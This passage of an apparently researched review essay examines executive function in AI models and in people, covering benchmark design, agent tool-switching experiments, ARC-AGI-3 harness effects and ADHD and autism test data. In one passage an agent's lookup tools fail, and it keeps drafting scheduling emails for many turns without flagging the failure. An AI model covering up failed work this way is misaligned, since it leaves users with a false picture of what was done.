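This is a practical problem for DeepMind's framework, which scores whole faculties. If scores on the tasks for a faculty do not correlate across models, a high average for executive functions may not predict how well a system will do on another executive task.

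### Measurement invariance between people and machines

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

Their argument relies on measurement invariance. In the simplest version of their model, a person's score on a test item is

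score = α + λ × ability + noise

where α is the score that someone with an ability of zero would get on average, and λ is how strongly the score depends on the ability. Full invariance requires that anyone with a given ability has the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. If α or λ differs between people and machines, equal scores do not imply equal ability.

Suppose a person and a model are equally good at inhibition. In the go/no-go task, the person has to answer within a second and wrongly presses on 20 per cent of the no-go trials. The model has no deadline and makes no errors. This difference in deadlines changes α, so the comparison is unfair even if better inhibition reduces errors in both. If the model also has no urge to press, its λ is zero and the test does not measure its inhibition.

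Sühr and colleagues use a personality test as their example, but the results on executive tests support much of their argument. The perfect go/no-go scores, the 50-digit memory and the low rate of perseverative errors would all mislead anyone who interpreted them as they would a person's. A low score can also mislead if the model has trouble reading an image.

Invariance would also be hard to establish because estimating λ requires a sample from a defined population, and researchers haven't agreed on what the population of language models is. The 54 models in *CogBattery* belong to 23 families, and members of a family share much of their design and training, so the models are much less independent than 54 people would be. A new generation of models could also make any estimate obsolete within months.

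Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction in people and machines, makes a related criticism in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture. She thinks many AI tests lack construct validity and rest on assumptions that hold only for people. She recommends better experiments, like those psychologists use with babies and animals, which, like AI systems, cannot explain how they reached an answer.

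One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when it could not see the questioner's face. It was reading facial expressions. Pfungst found this out by changing the conditions, without needing to know whether a horse's arithmetic is invariant with a person's.

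### The opposite mistake

Sceptics can also be too strict. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against dismissing a competence because a system does not achieve it in the human way. Mitchell similarly distinguishes competence from performance. A system may have an ability but fail to show it because the task also requires something else. Young babies, for example, may know that a hidden toy still exists but fail to search for it because they cannot coordinate the movements. In her group's work on visual puzzles, models sometimes produced the correct rule but failed to apply it because they got the size of the grid wrong.

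The flanker results are a good test of the warning. A model that writes several hundred words before naming the middle letter is not inhibiting anything the way a person does. But it ignores the distracting letters and gets the right answer, so it succeeds by a functional standard. The time it takes to write that much may be a good reason not to use it for quick decisions, but it would be unfair to call its success fake. The same applies to a model that rereads its earlier moves when a person would have to remember them.

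This warning has limits, because if every failure could be blamed on a badly worded prompt or an awkward format, no result would ever count against a model. Anyone who blames the prompt or format should be able to point to a condition in which the model succeeds. Such a condition exists for GPT-5, which solved the box task with text. De Langis and colleagues tried repeatedly to find one for their card-sorting models and did not, and Wang and Sun had little more success with instructions to forget. In those cases, the simplest explanation is that the models were bad at the task.

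Misunderstanding is also hard to separate from poor executive control. A model may fail because it never understood the instruction, or it may state the instruction correctly and then stop following it. The second is a failure to keep a goal active, which Friedman and Miyake regard as central to executive function. Haznitrama and colleagues found this second pattern among the weaker models on image-based card sorting, where most errors came after the model had found the right rule.

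The invariance objection is therefore strongest against claims about level, such as that a model has better inhibition than 80 per cent of people. It has much less force against an experiment that changes one thing and compares a model with itself. Such an experiment can measure how an old word meaning or many outdated values affect the model, and the result doesn't depend on how people perform. Sühr and colleagues themselves regard the ease of such interventions as an advantage of AI research over psychology.

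Burnell and colleagues' percentiles require comparing how well people and machines score, and their plan to give both the same tasks would remove some of the unfairness. Hou and colleagues did not test anyone on their text versions, so their human figures come from people who faced deadlines and had to remember what they had seen. Haznitrama and colleagues gave their 11 participants the history of their own moves. This small change raised the average score on the box task from 0.90 to 0.98, removing most of their errors. It left α and λ unmeasured but made the comparison with the models much fairer.

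## Executive control in AI agents doing long tasks

Most of the laboratory tests ask a model for short answers to artificial questions. Developers also use models as agents, which act over many steps and usually call software tools. An agent arranging a business trip might search for flights, check them against a calendar and draft an email. If it forgets that the traveller wanted to approve the cost first, it has failed, even if it did each step well. Failures like this are the practical reason for including executive functions in measures of AI capability. Someone who relies on an agent needs to know that it will keep to the goal, whatever its score on a Stroop task.

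But long tasks go wrong for many reasons. An agent that seems to have lost track of its goal may have been given an ambiguous instruction, or software may have deleted its earlier work.

### How small errors add up

An agent can fail a long task without any lapse of control, because small errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes *t* steps with probability *p* to the power *t*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to work out how long a task an agent can complete half the time:

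steps = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

If errors are independent, an agent with 99 per cent accuracy per step has a 50 per cent chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement that would barely change the agent's score on a test of single steps therefore lets it complete tasks ten times as long with the same reliability.

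Real models did worse than this formula suggests. Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is worth 12 and "chair" is worth −5, the correct answers are 12 and then 7. The task requires updating but no planning, because the prompt supplies each step.

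All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a total that was already wrong.

To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation record to contain more or fewer wrong totals. Even with an entirely correct record, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Adding errors to the record lowered it further. The researchers suspect that models trained to predict likely text tend to follow a series of mistakes with more mistakes. People usually improve at a repetitive task with practice, so a test designed for people might not measure this weakness.

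Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the study is now more useful for explaining where errors come from than for showing how many steps agents can complete.

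### Instructions that matter later

The running total comes up at every turn, but some instructions matter only at the end of a task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested three models on prompts that combined a writing task with a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters or ending with a set phrase. It then added extra questions to the prompt and used a program to check whether the response still obeyed the rule.

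The models followed the rules 86 to 89 per cent of the time without extra questions, and 67 to 72 per cent of the time with five arithmetic problems added. Rules about the end of the response were among the worst affected. With one arithmetic problem in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1's success at ending with the required phrase fell by 50 percentage points, while compliance with bans on particular words barely fell. These figures are rough because each type of rule had only six prompts. Mittal argues that the difference arises because a ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas the final phrase is due only after hundreds of words about something else.

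The wording of the prompts may also explain these failures. A prompt might include an instruction to end an essay with a set phrase, then an arithmetic problem to solve. A model that ended the essay with the phrase and then solved the problem would fail the check without having forgotten anything.

Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 per cent when Mittal labelled the rule as important and added a reminder at the end. But this version also dropped the original writing task. The models had less to do, and the rule now clearly covered the whole response, so the reminder may explain only part of the increase.

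Formatting rules also made the models worse at the other task. Adding a rule to a single arithmetic problem lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 93 to 86 per cent. Its accuracy was only 27 per cent on three problems with a rule, but that larger drop reflects the extra problems as well as the rule.

### When a tool silently stops working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the idea of card sorting to agents. In this version, the hidden rule is which tools work. A "harness" is the software that connects a model to tools and records what the model has done.

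In the main experiment, an agent handles 90 scheduling requests in one session. One request is to find 75 minutes for Hiroshi and Lena on a Tuesday morning and draft an email without sending it. The agent has three groups of five tools for looking up free times. The tools have different names but do the same job. Only one group works at any time, and the other two return just a failure message.

Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then continues the session in three copies. A works again in the first, B keeps working in the second, and C works for the first time in the third. After turn 65, Ye splits the A and C copies in the same way. The copy in which B keeps working shows what the agent would have done without a change. Psychologists can't do this with people, because people can't return to turn 40 with the memories they had then.

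Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, starts with the share of the agent's lookup calls that go to the working group in each period after the first change. It then multiplies the shares:

accuracy = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

where *K* is the number of periods. Suppose an agent calls one working tool and one failing tool on every turn. Its share is 0.5 in each period, so its accuracy is 0.25 after two periods and 0.125 after three, although it finds a meeting time on every turn.

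Such extra calls do not affect the completion rate. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working lookup tool, uses the supporting tools it needs and takes no forbidden action, such as sending the email. The table shows the results over 16 runs for the path from A to B to C, where the last group is new.

| Model | Set-shifting accuracy | Share of calls to C after the change | Turns with no call to C | Turns completed |
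|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 13% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.40 | 34% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 39% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.15 | 0.23 | 57% | 39% |

DeepSeek has by far the best set-shifting accuracy, but GPT-5.5 completes the most turns, so choosing an agent by accuracy would mean fewer meetings get arranged.

DeepSeek's failures look like the perseverative errors people make in card sorting. In 12 of its 16 runs, it had settled on B before the change, and whenever it then failed to use C, it went back to B. In another run, it had used only A from the start. At turn 41 it called two A tools, noted "All failed", took a time from a time-zone tool and drafted the email anyway. It did much the same for the next 24 turns. A user who saw only the emails might not have noticed anything wrong.

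MiMo, by contrast, had settled on B in only two of its 16 runs, so it usually had no firm habit to abandon. The models that de Langis and colleagues tested on card sorting had the same problem.

### Whether GPT-5.5 was inflexible

GPT-5.5's accuracy was low mostly because it called other groups alongside the working one. It did this even in the copy where B kept working. Only 52 per cent of its calls there went to B, so its score would have been low even if it had no difficulty shifting.

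In a separate experiment with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups on each turn when Ye described them as parts of one service, but about one when Ye described them as competing providers. The descriptions of the scheduling tools didn't specify how the groups were related, so calling several may have been a reasonable precaution. Ye notes that redundant calls protect against failures, although they take longer and put more load on the services.

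But it was an imperfect precaution. GPT-5.5 missed the new group completely on 13 per cent of turns, and it completed only 69 per cent when C first appeared after a return to A. Also, a group that had just failed in this test would keep failing until the next change, so there was little reason to keep trying it for 25 turns.

The accuracy score doesn't distinguish an agent that called several groups at once from one that tried the old group first, saw it fail and moved on. An agent that tried the old group first on every turn would be repeating a perseverative error and correcting it each time. Giving GPT-5.5 a more informative failure message, which said that a tool was temporarily unavailable, left its accuracy on one path almost the same, at 0.05 compared with 0.06.

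A short instruction helped far more. Ye told the agents to keep using whichever tool had worked most recently, to change groups as soon as it failed, and to avoid mixing groups. GPT-5.5's average accuracy over all the paths rose from 0.14 to 0.86. The instruction describes almost exactly the behaviour that the score rewards, so GPT-5.5 was evidently already able to shift cleanly. Its low score came mostly from using a different strategy, which was often a good one.

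Some of the inflexibility was probably real, because missing the only working group doesn't help under any strategy. GPT-5.5 missed a new group on 18 per cent of turns without the instruction, but never with it.

The instruction also raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo's only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32. MiMo and Gemini are better examples of poor control because they did badly even with a winning strategy in the prompt. In six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 99 per cent of turns after C first appeared, while also calling other groups. When A returned, the model sent 97 per cent of its calls to A. An agent can evidently try several options in unfamiliar conditions and still commit to one it knows when familiar conditions return.

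### The benchmarks from DeepMind's competition

Ye's agents could do well on one measure and badly on another, so the results of an executive function benchmark depend heavily on how it is scored. The competition that Burnell and colleagues launched in March 2026 on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, produced several such benchmarks.

Turn Bench won the executive functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by its co-author zxsimon, describes two sets of simple turn-based games, each with four variants. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them. The target changes partway through, which may make the current plan bad. The battle games resemble Pokémon, with three creatures on each side. The player has to discover which creatures are effective against which, and in some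 variants this changes during the battle.

In one farm game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It described this as a critical mistake, wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. Like Diamond's three-year-olds in the card sort, it identified the problem but did not act on it. In a battle game, Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn, then spent about ten turns checking alternatives it had already identified as worse. It committed to the match just as the effectiveness rules reversed, and then did not look for a new one.

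Five people tested the winning entry and found its battle games easy. Five testers are enough to show that a game is playable, but not to show how a model compares with the representative sample of adults in DeepMind's protocol. To save computing costs, the farm games award a win as soon as the model changes to the right plan. That is reasonable if, as zxsimon observed, models that change almost always go on to win, but it makes the score weak evidence of whether a model sticks to its new plan. Zxsimon doubts that the results predict performance in real work and says the benchmark doesn't closely match such work and hasn't proved stable when the prompts change.

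*ExProf-Bench*, by another entrant, gedp, tested 33 models on text tasks based on clinical tests. The planning task was easy, with an average pass rate of 0.88. The most revealing task, which required models to alternate between two sets of items, had an average of 0.51, and many models either nearly always passed or nearly always failed. Larger models did not always do better, as GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.95 and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.40.

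Some of gedp's other conclusions don't follow from the results. The final score leaves out a search task because gedp says models perform at chance on it, around 50 per cent, but they averaged 94 per cent. The benchmark also labels some models as having "Executive Impairment", based on norms from 1,637 adults. Those norms come from a questionnaire about everyday behaviour, and such ratings agree only weakly with test scores. Nobody has given the benchmark's own items to a human sample, a step gedp lists as future work.

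Lothian, in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, has models assign employees to shifts and scores them against the best possible schedule rather than against people. A program calculates that schedule, which is worth 100 points. As the problems grew from 105 slots to 3,360, the average score fell from 81.5 on the small ones to 58.3 on the medium ones and 28.6 on the large ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 100, 98.9 and 53.8. The test gives a clear measure of how much planning a model can handle, and it doesn't depend on choosing a human comparison group. But as with the Tower of London, an ordinary program can get full marks without planning as people do.

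### Exploring without instructions

All three Kaggle benchmarks give the model its goal, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games from the ARC Prize Foundation, does not. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player has up to five keys and can also undo an action or select a cell. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

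The player has to explore, learn how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The last two correspond closely to goal setting and planning in DeepMind's list of executive functions. The games test inhibition much less directly. Their rules are also deterministic, so a good score is only weak evidence that an agent would notice a tool silently failing.

*Schema* (2026) explains that an agent earns full credit for a level if it finishes in no more actions than the human baseline, and that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it gets (20/40)², or a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score.

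ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed the level. A score of 100 per cent is therefore well above what a typical person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51 per cent when the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched in March 2026. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised it to 7.78 per cent. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and Faisal (2026) gives the scores of later models in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep.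 The adapted harness uses the company's own method of preserving earlier work.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the adapted harness, one version of GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. By this measure, frontier agents went from failing almost completely at exploring and planning to outperforming most people in about six months.

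### Control in the model or in its software

The model is the same in both columns of the table, so the gaps come from the software. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point about GPT-6 Astra in its title, but the title is only partly right, because the adapted harness cannot play the games without a model.

Earlier results show that evaluators can easily blame a model for problems caused by the software running it. In the spring, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both of which scored under 1 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported the findings as errors of reasoning. OpenAI then examined the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000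 characters.

When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from earlier moves and summarised long records instead of cutting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. A model that has to work out the game again before each move will seem unable to hold a plan, even if it could hold one with its earlier reasoning available.

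OpenAI changed both settings together, so the rise doesn't show how much each contributed. In ARC Prize's tests with reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 per cent with the standard harness and 96.7 per cent with the adapted one. If Astra did little private reasoning at that setting, the software had little to preserve, and much of the gain may have come from a better record of the game. With the adapted harness, raising the effort added at most about three points.

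ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which condition matters more. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness, which treats all companies alike and makes the model decide what to write down. Judging what will be useful later is arguably an executive ability. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its customers use.

The adapted harness seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human players had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. A person who lost those thoughts after every move and had to rely on notes would be playing with severe amnesia. The standard harness has an advantage for comparing models with each other, because no company designed it around its own product.

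Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, does much more than preserve memory. It makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and revise the program when they are wrong. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, and a combination of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored about 99 per cent. These scores are somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Even so, Sol had scored only 13.3 per cent on the same games with the official harness.

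In Schema, the software supplies the routine for checking a plan and abandoning it when it fails, which is close to what psychologists mean by executive control. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did something similar with less help. On the standard harness, it invented a shorthand for the rules of each game and used it to track unfinished plans. The model seems to have performed some of the control that developers had previously built into the software.

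Someone who wants a task done has little reason to care where the control comes from, as long as it also works on the next task. Ye's instruction worked because the person who wrote it already knew that tools would fail without warning and what to do about it, so much of the control in that experiment came from that person. Software that preserves an agent's earlier reasoning does not depend on anyone knowing what will go wrong, so the case for counting it as part of the system is much stronger. Schema is harder to classify, since it works across many games but its designers knew what kind of games they were. Running the same harness unchanged on a different kind of long task would show how much of the control was general.

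## What ADHD and autism show about executive function and intelligence

People also rely on external aids for some of their executive control. A phone alarm can remind someone of an appointment they would otherwise miss, much as software can store an AI agent's plan. Few would say that a person who depends on alarms lacks general intelligence. ADHD and autism raise the same issue on a larger scale, because people with either diagnosis score lower on executive function tests on average. How much this matters for a definition of AGI depends partly on how low the scores are and how many people have them.

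### The size of the gap

Researchers usually report the gap between two groups as an effect size, which is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

*Validity of the executive function theory of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* (Willcutt et al., 2005) pooled 83 studies of 3,734 people with ADHD and 2,969 without. The groups with ADHD did worse on every executive task, with effect sizes from 0.46 to 0.69. The gaps were strongest and most consistent for inhibition, working memory, planning and vigilance (staying alert during a long, dull task). Differences in intelligence did not explain the gaps.

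*ADHD*, a review of research on children and adolescents, reports similar figures from a later summary of 34 meta-analyses. The average gap between people with and without ADHD was 0.54 for working memory, 0.52 for inhibition and 0.51 for planning, but only 0.35 for shifting. It was also 0.51 for intelligence and school achievement, so executive tests separate the groups about as well as much broader measures. The gaps were smaller in adults, who matter most for comparisons with machines.

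The autism figures come mainly from *Autism spectrum disorders* (Demetriou, Lampit and colleagues, 2018), which combined 235 studies with 14,081 participants. The effect size on tests was 0.48 overall and ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 across six areas, including inhibition, planning and working memory, with no significant differences between areas. The effect size on questionnaires was much larger, at 1.84, which is another sign that ratings and tests measure different things.

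Estimates for particular abilities vary more than this suggests. *Associations Between Second-Language Proficiency and Executive Functions in Autistic and Neurotypical Children* cites a newer meta-analysis that puts the gap in cognitive flexibility at 0.6 to 0.8 for autistic children. However, *Slow but Steady* notes that differences between autistic and non-autistic groups have been shrinking, and that it remains unclear how important executive difficulties are to autism. Demetriou and colleagues also found smaller gaps in more recent studies and suggest that the diagnosis has broadened.

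### How many people score in the typical range

With an effect size of 0.48, the two groups mostly overlap. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the average is 0 for the comparison group and −0.48 for the autistic group, measured in standard deviations. The curves cross halfway between the averages, at −0.24. About 40.5 per cent of the comparison group scores below that point and about 40.5 per cent of the autistic group scores above it, so the curves share about 81 per cent of their area.

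The table converts the same curves into people, taking the typical range to be anything within one standard deviation of the comparison group's average.

| Score | Per 100 people in the comparison group | Per 100 autistic people |
|---|---|---|
| Below the typical range | 16 | 30 |
| In the typical range | 68 | 63 |
| Above the typical range | 16 | 7 |

On an average executive test, about 70 in 100 autistic people score in the typical range or above it. Even with a gap of 0.69, the largest that Willcutt and colleagues found for ADHD, 62 in 100 would. Low scores are nearly twice as common in the autistic group, which matters to a school planning support, but the diagnosis predicts any one person's score poorly.

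Unreliable tests understate the gap between groups. If a test has a reliability of 0.6, a measured effect of 0.48 implies a gap of about 0.62 in the underlying ability (0.48 divided by the square root of 0.6). The two groups would still overlap by 76 per cent.

Demetriou and colleagues examined whether any test could help diagnose autism, for which they required an overlap below 15 per cent. They defined overlap more strictly, as the area the two curves share divided by the total area they cover, so an effect of 0.48 gives an overlap of 68 per cent. An overlap below 15 per cent requires an effect above about 2.2. Very few measures achieved this, and most of those that did came from a single questionnaire.

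These figures are too optimistic because of who was sampled. Kofler, Soto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Executive function deficits in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and autism spectrum disorder* that studies of both conditions usually exclude children with low IQs, and that most autism samples consist of people who need little support. Between 19 and 35 per cent of autistic people also have an intellectual disability. The 81 per cent overlap describes the autistic people researchers tend to test, and it would probably be smaller for the whole spectrum.

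### Differences within each diagnosis

A group's average can be low because everyone scores slightly lower or because some people score much lower. If 40 per cent of a group scored 1.2 standard deviations below the comparison average and the other 60 per cent matched it, the group's average would be 0.48 standard deviations lower (0.4 × 1.2). In *Causal Heterogeneity in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2005), Nigg, Willcutt and colleagues raised this problem for theories that trace ADHD to one faulty mechanism, because researchers had mostly tested those theories by comparing groups. They asked whether ADHD needs subtypes defined by cognitive impairment.

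Counts of individuals suggest that the second pattern is closer to the truth. *Cognitive Profiles are Better Predictors of Literacy Attainment Than Diagnostic Outcomes* describes a study by Coghill of children with ADHD who had never taken medication for it. On nine tasks, 41 per cent had difficulty with the executive ones, 40 per cent had difficulty only with other tasks, such as short-term memory, and nearly a fifth had no significant difficulty. In an earlier sample that Kofler and colleagues tested, 62 per cent of the children had difficulty with working memory, 38 per cent with shifting and 27 per cent with inhibition. Although 89 per cent had at least one of these difficulties, more than half of the sample had exactly one and only 4 per cent had all three.

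The gap between Coghill's 41 per cent and Kofler's 89 per cent comes partly from differences in the tests. Kofler and colleagues argue that clinics rely on tests designed to detect brain injury or dementia, which are too crude to detect the subtler difficulties of ADHD. Some of these tests barely measure the ability they are named after. For example, in the working-memory part of a widely used intelligence test for children, general intelligence accounts for 24 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores, while a separate working-memory factor accounts for less than 3 per cent.

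One simple repair changed how backward digit span is given and scored. Usually, the child repeats increasingly long lists of digits in reverse order, and the tester stops after several failures. Kofler and colleagues describe a study that gave children with ADHD every list and credited each digit in the right place. The long lists that a tester would normally skip turned out to be the ones that tested working memory. With both changes, the score's correlation with reasoning fell from 0.49 to 0.15, while its correlations with better measures of working memory rose to between 0.53 and 0.58.

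Kofler and colleagues also cite an estimate that on tests with heavy working-memory demands, the gap between children with and without ADHD is about 2 standard deviations, and that 98 per cent of children with ADHD score below average. The second figure seems to be calculated from the first rather than counted, because if scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 2.05 standard deviations puts 98 per cent of one group below the other's average. A study that tested three working-memory processes separately found a gap of 1.34 standard deviations for reordering items, 0.64 for updating, and almost none for remembering items while doing a second task. So the deficit can be large, but its size depends on what the child has to do with the information.

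Some typical children would also have at least one difficulty by chance. If a "difficulty" meant a score in the lowest tenth and three tests were unrelated, 27 per cent of them would (1 − 0.9³). That is well below the 89 per cent in ADHD, so the excess is real, but a single low score is less unusual than it sounds.

Diagnosis and cognitive profile also match poorly when researchers group people by test scores. Al-Saoud's undergraduate thesis, *A Transdiagnostic Examination of Cognitive Heterogeneity in Children and Adolescents*, used an algorithm to sort 1,529 young people by their results on 12 online tests of memory, reasoning and verbal ability. Some had ADHD, autism or both, and others had no diagnosis. The algorithm found six clusters, and a person's diagnosis did not correspond to their cluster.

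Willcutt and colleagues concluded that executive weaknesses are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to cause all cases of ADHD. Kofler and colleagues reported that 47 per cent of young people with autism have at least one executive deficit. Neither diagnosis is therefore a good proxy for poor executive function, so the argument about intelligence has to start from people with low executive function scores, whatever their diagnosis.

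### Spiky profiles

Many neurodivergent writers say the gap between their strengths and weaknesses sets them apart more than any particular weakness does. They call this a "spiky profile", after the peaks and troughs on a graph of scores. Stimpunks' *Spiky Profile*, a glossary page that collects such accounts, quotes an autistic writer for NeuroClastic who says that "we are good at some things, bad at other things", and that the difference tends to be much greater than for most people. Damian Milton, also quoted there, says he chose "spiky" because he disliked "islets of ability" and "uneven profile". Others credit the psychologist Francesca Happé with the term.

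*Neurodiversity at work*, an article that Stimpunks also quotes, defines a spiky profile as one in which a person's scores span two or more standard deviations, whereas a neurotypical person's scores lie within one or two standard deviations of each other. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, a person with a spiky profile has a gap of at least 30 points between their highest and lowest scores.

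*Cognitive Profile in Autism and ADHD* (Wilson, 2024) is the nearest thing to a test of the idea. It is a meta-analysis covering more than 1,800 people who took the current Wechsler tests, the most widely used intelligence tests. These tests give separate scores for verbal ability, reasoning, working memory and processing speed, each with a population average of 100. The table shows how far the autism and ADHD groups fell below 100 on the two abilities where Wilson found reliable differences.

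| Group | Working memory | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic adults | No reliable difference | 13.3 points |
| Autistic children | 10.9 points | 13.4 points |
| Adults with ADHD | 4.8 points | No reliable difference |
| Children with ADHD | 6.3 points | 7.7 points |

Verbal ability and reasoning were close to 100 in all four groups. Autistic people have an uneven profile on average, with processing speed about 10 points below their reasoning. *Cognitive Profile of Autism and Intellectual Disorder in Wechsler's Scales*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 31 studies, found the same pattern. The ADHD profiles were nearly flat, and in children no score differed reliably from reasoning.

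Ten points is much less than 30, but group averages can't show whether individuals have spiky profiles. If half of a group scored 115 for reasoning and 85 for speed, and the other half scored the reverse, everyone would have a 30-point gap but the group's average profile would be flat. Wilson acknowledges this limitation and mentions two studies of individuals. They found large discrepancies about twice as often in autistic adults as in the general population, but both studies were small and the result could be due to chance.

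There is also some doubt about what the troughs mean. The Wechsler speed tests require quick hand movements as well as quick thinking, and Wilson notes that autistic people may do relatively well on a test of perceptual speed that requires no movement. In a study of 349 autistic children that Wilson reviews, scores on two subtests were lower than the children's other results would predict, so the test did not work quite the same way for them as for other children. Nader, Jelenic and Soulières (2015), in *Discrepancy between WISC-III and WISC-IV Cognitive Profile in Autism Spectrum*, report that autistic children's measured intelligence depends much more on the choice of test than other children's does. Measurement invariance, which is hard to establish between people and machines, can evidently fail between groups of people too.

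For autism, the evidence supports a mild version of the claim, in which good reasoning accompanies slower performance on timed tasks. For ADHD, many people recognise the description in themselves, but nobody has shown that it holds for most people with the diagnosis. The Wechsler tests don't measure inhibition, shifting or planning directly, so they could miss spikes that an executive test would find.

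### Intelligent people with low executive scores

The case against making executive function a requirement for general intelligence runs as follows:

1. Some people score low on tests of executive function.
2. Some of these people are plainly generally intelligent.
3. If a high score were necessary for general intelligence, nobody with a low score could be generally intelligent.
4. A high score is therefore not necessary.

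The logic is sound, so anyone who disagrees must dispute one of the first two steps. The first is well supported. For the second, there is better evidence than anecdotes about absent-minded professors. Studies of ADHD usually exclude children with low IQs, so most of the children in whom Kofler and colleagues found an executive difficulty presumably had normal or higher IQs. The patients with frontal lobe damage who reasoned well but could not run their errands are a more extreme example.

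Someone could object that this argument is circular, because it judges intelligence by IQ, which hardly tests inhibition or shifting. The objection is fair if "general intelligence" is meant in the AI sense, since a person who never finishes anything is less generally competent than their IQ suggests. But people who know such a person tend to call them clever and disorganised rather than unintelligent.

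A better reply is that people with low scores still have some executive control. A child who scores in the lowest tenth on an inhibition test still stops at the kerb, waits for the tester to finish speaking and follows an odd rule for several minutes. Taking the test at all requires some ability to hold on to a goal. The argument therefore shows that people can be intelligent with less executive control than most, but not whether someone or something with none could be.

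Many people also compensate. Demetriou and colleagues found generally smaller gaps in autistic adults than in younger people, and suggest that maturity, compensating strategies or both could explain this. A person might put the keys in the same bowl every evening, or do all the shopping from a standing list. These habits reduce the need for control on the day, but someone has to plan them first. Only 4 per cent of children with ADHD were impaired in all three areas, so most have at least one executive ability in reasonable order, which may help to cover for a weak one.

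Compensation is rarely complete. *Empirical examination of executive functioning, ADHD associated behaviors, and functional impairments* compared 40 adults with persistent ADHD, 21 whose childhood ADHD had remitted and 54 who had never had it. Their average scores on a scale of everyday problems with planning and organisation were 19.4, 17.2 and 14.1 respectively, so even the remitted group reported more trouble than those who had never had ADHD. Ratings like these are somewhat circular, since Kofler and colleagues note that some questionnaires repeat the diagnostic criteria for ADHD almost word for word. But circularity is a less complete explanation for the remitted group's scores, because those adults no longer met the criteria.

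Autistic people may have the most difficulty with the kinds of tasks that the tests measure least well. *Metacognitive Aspects of Executive Function Are Highly Associated with Social Functioning* reports that they have more trouble with open-ended tasks than with structured ones. In some of the studies Wilson reviews, autistic adults with lower working memory and processing speed scores also managed less well in practical daily life, with moderate correlations of 0.40 to 0.49.

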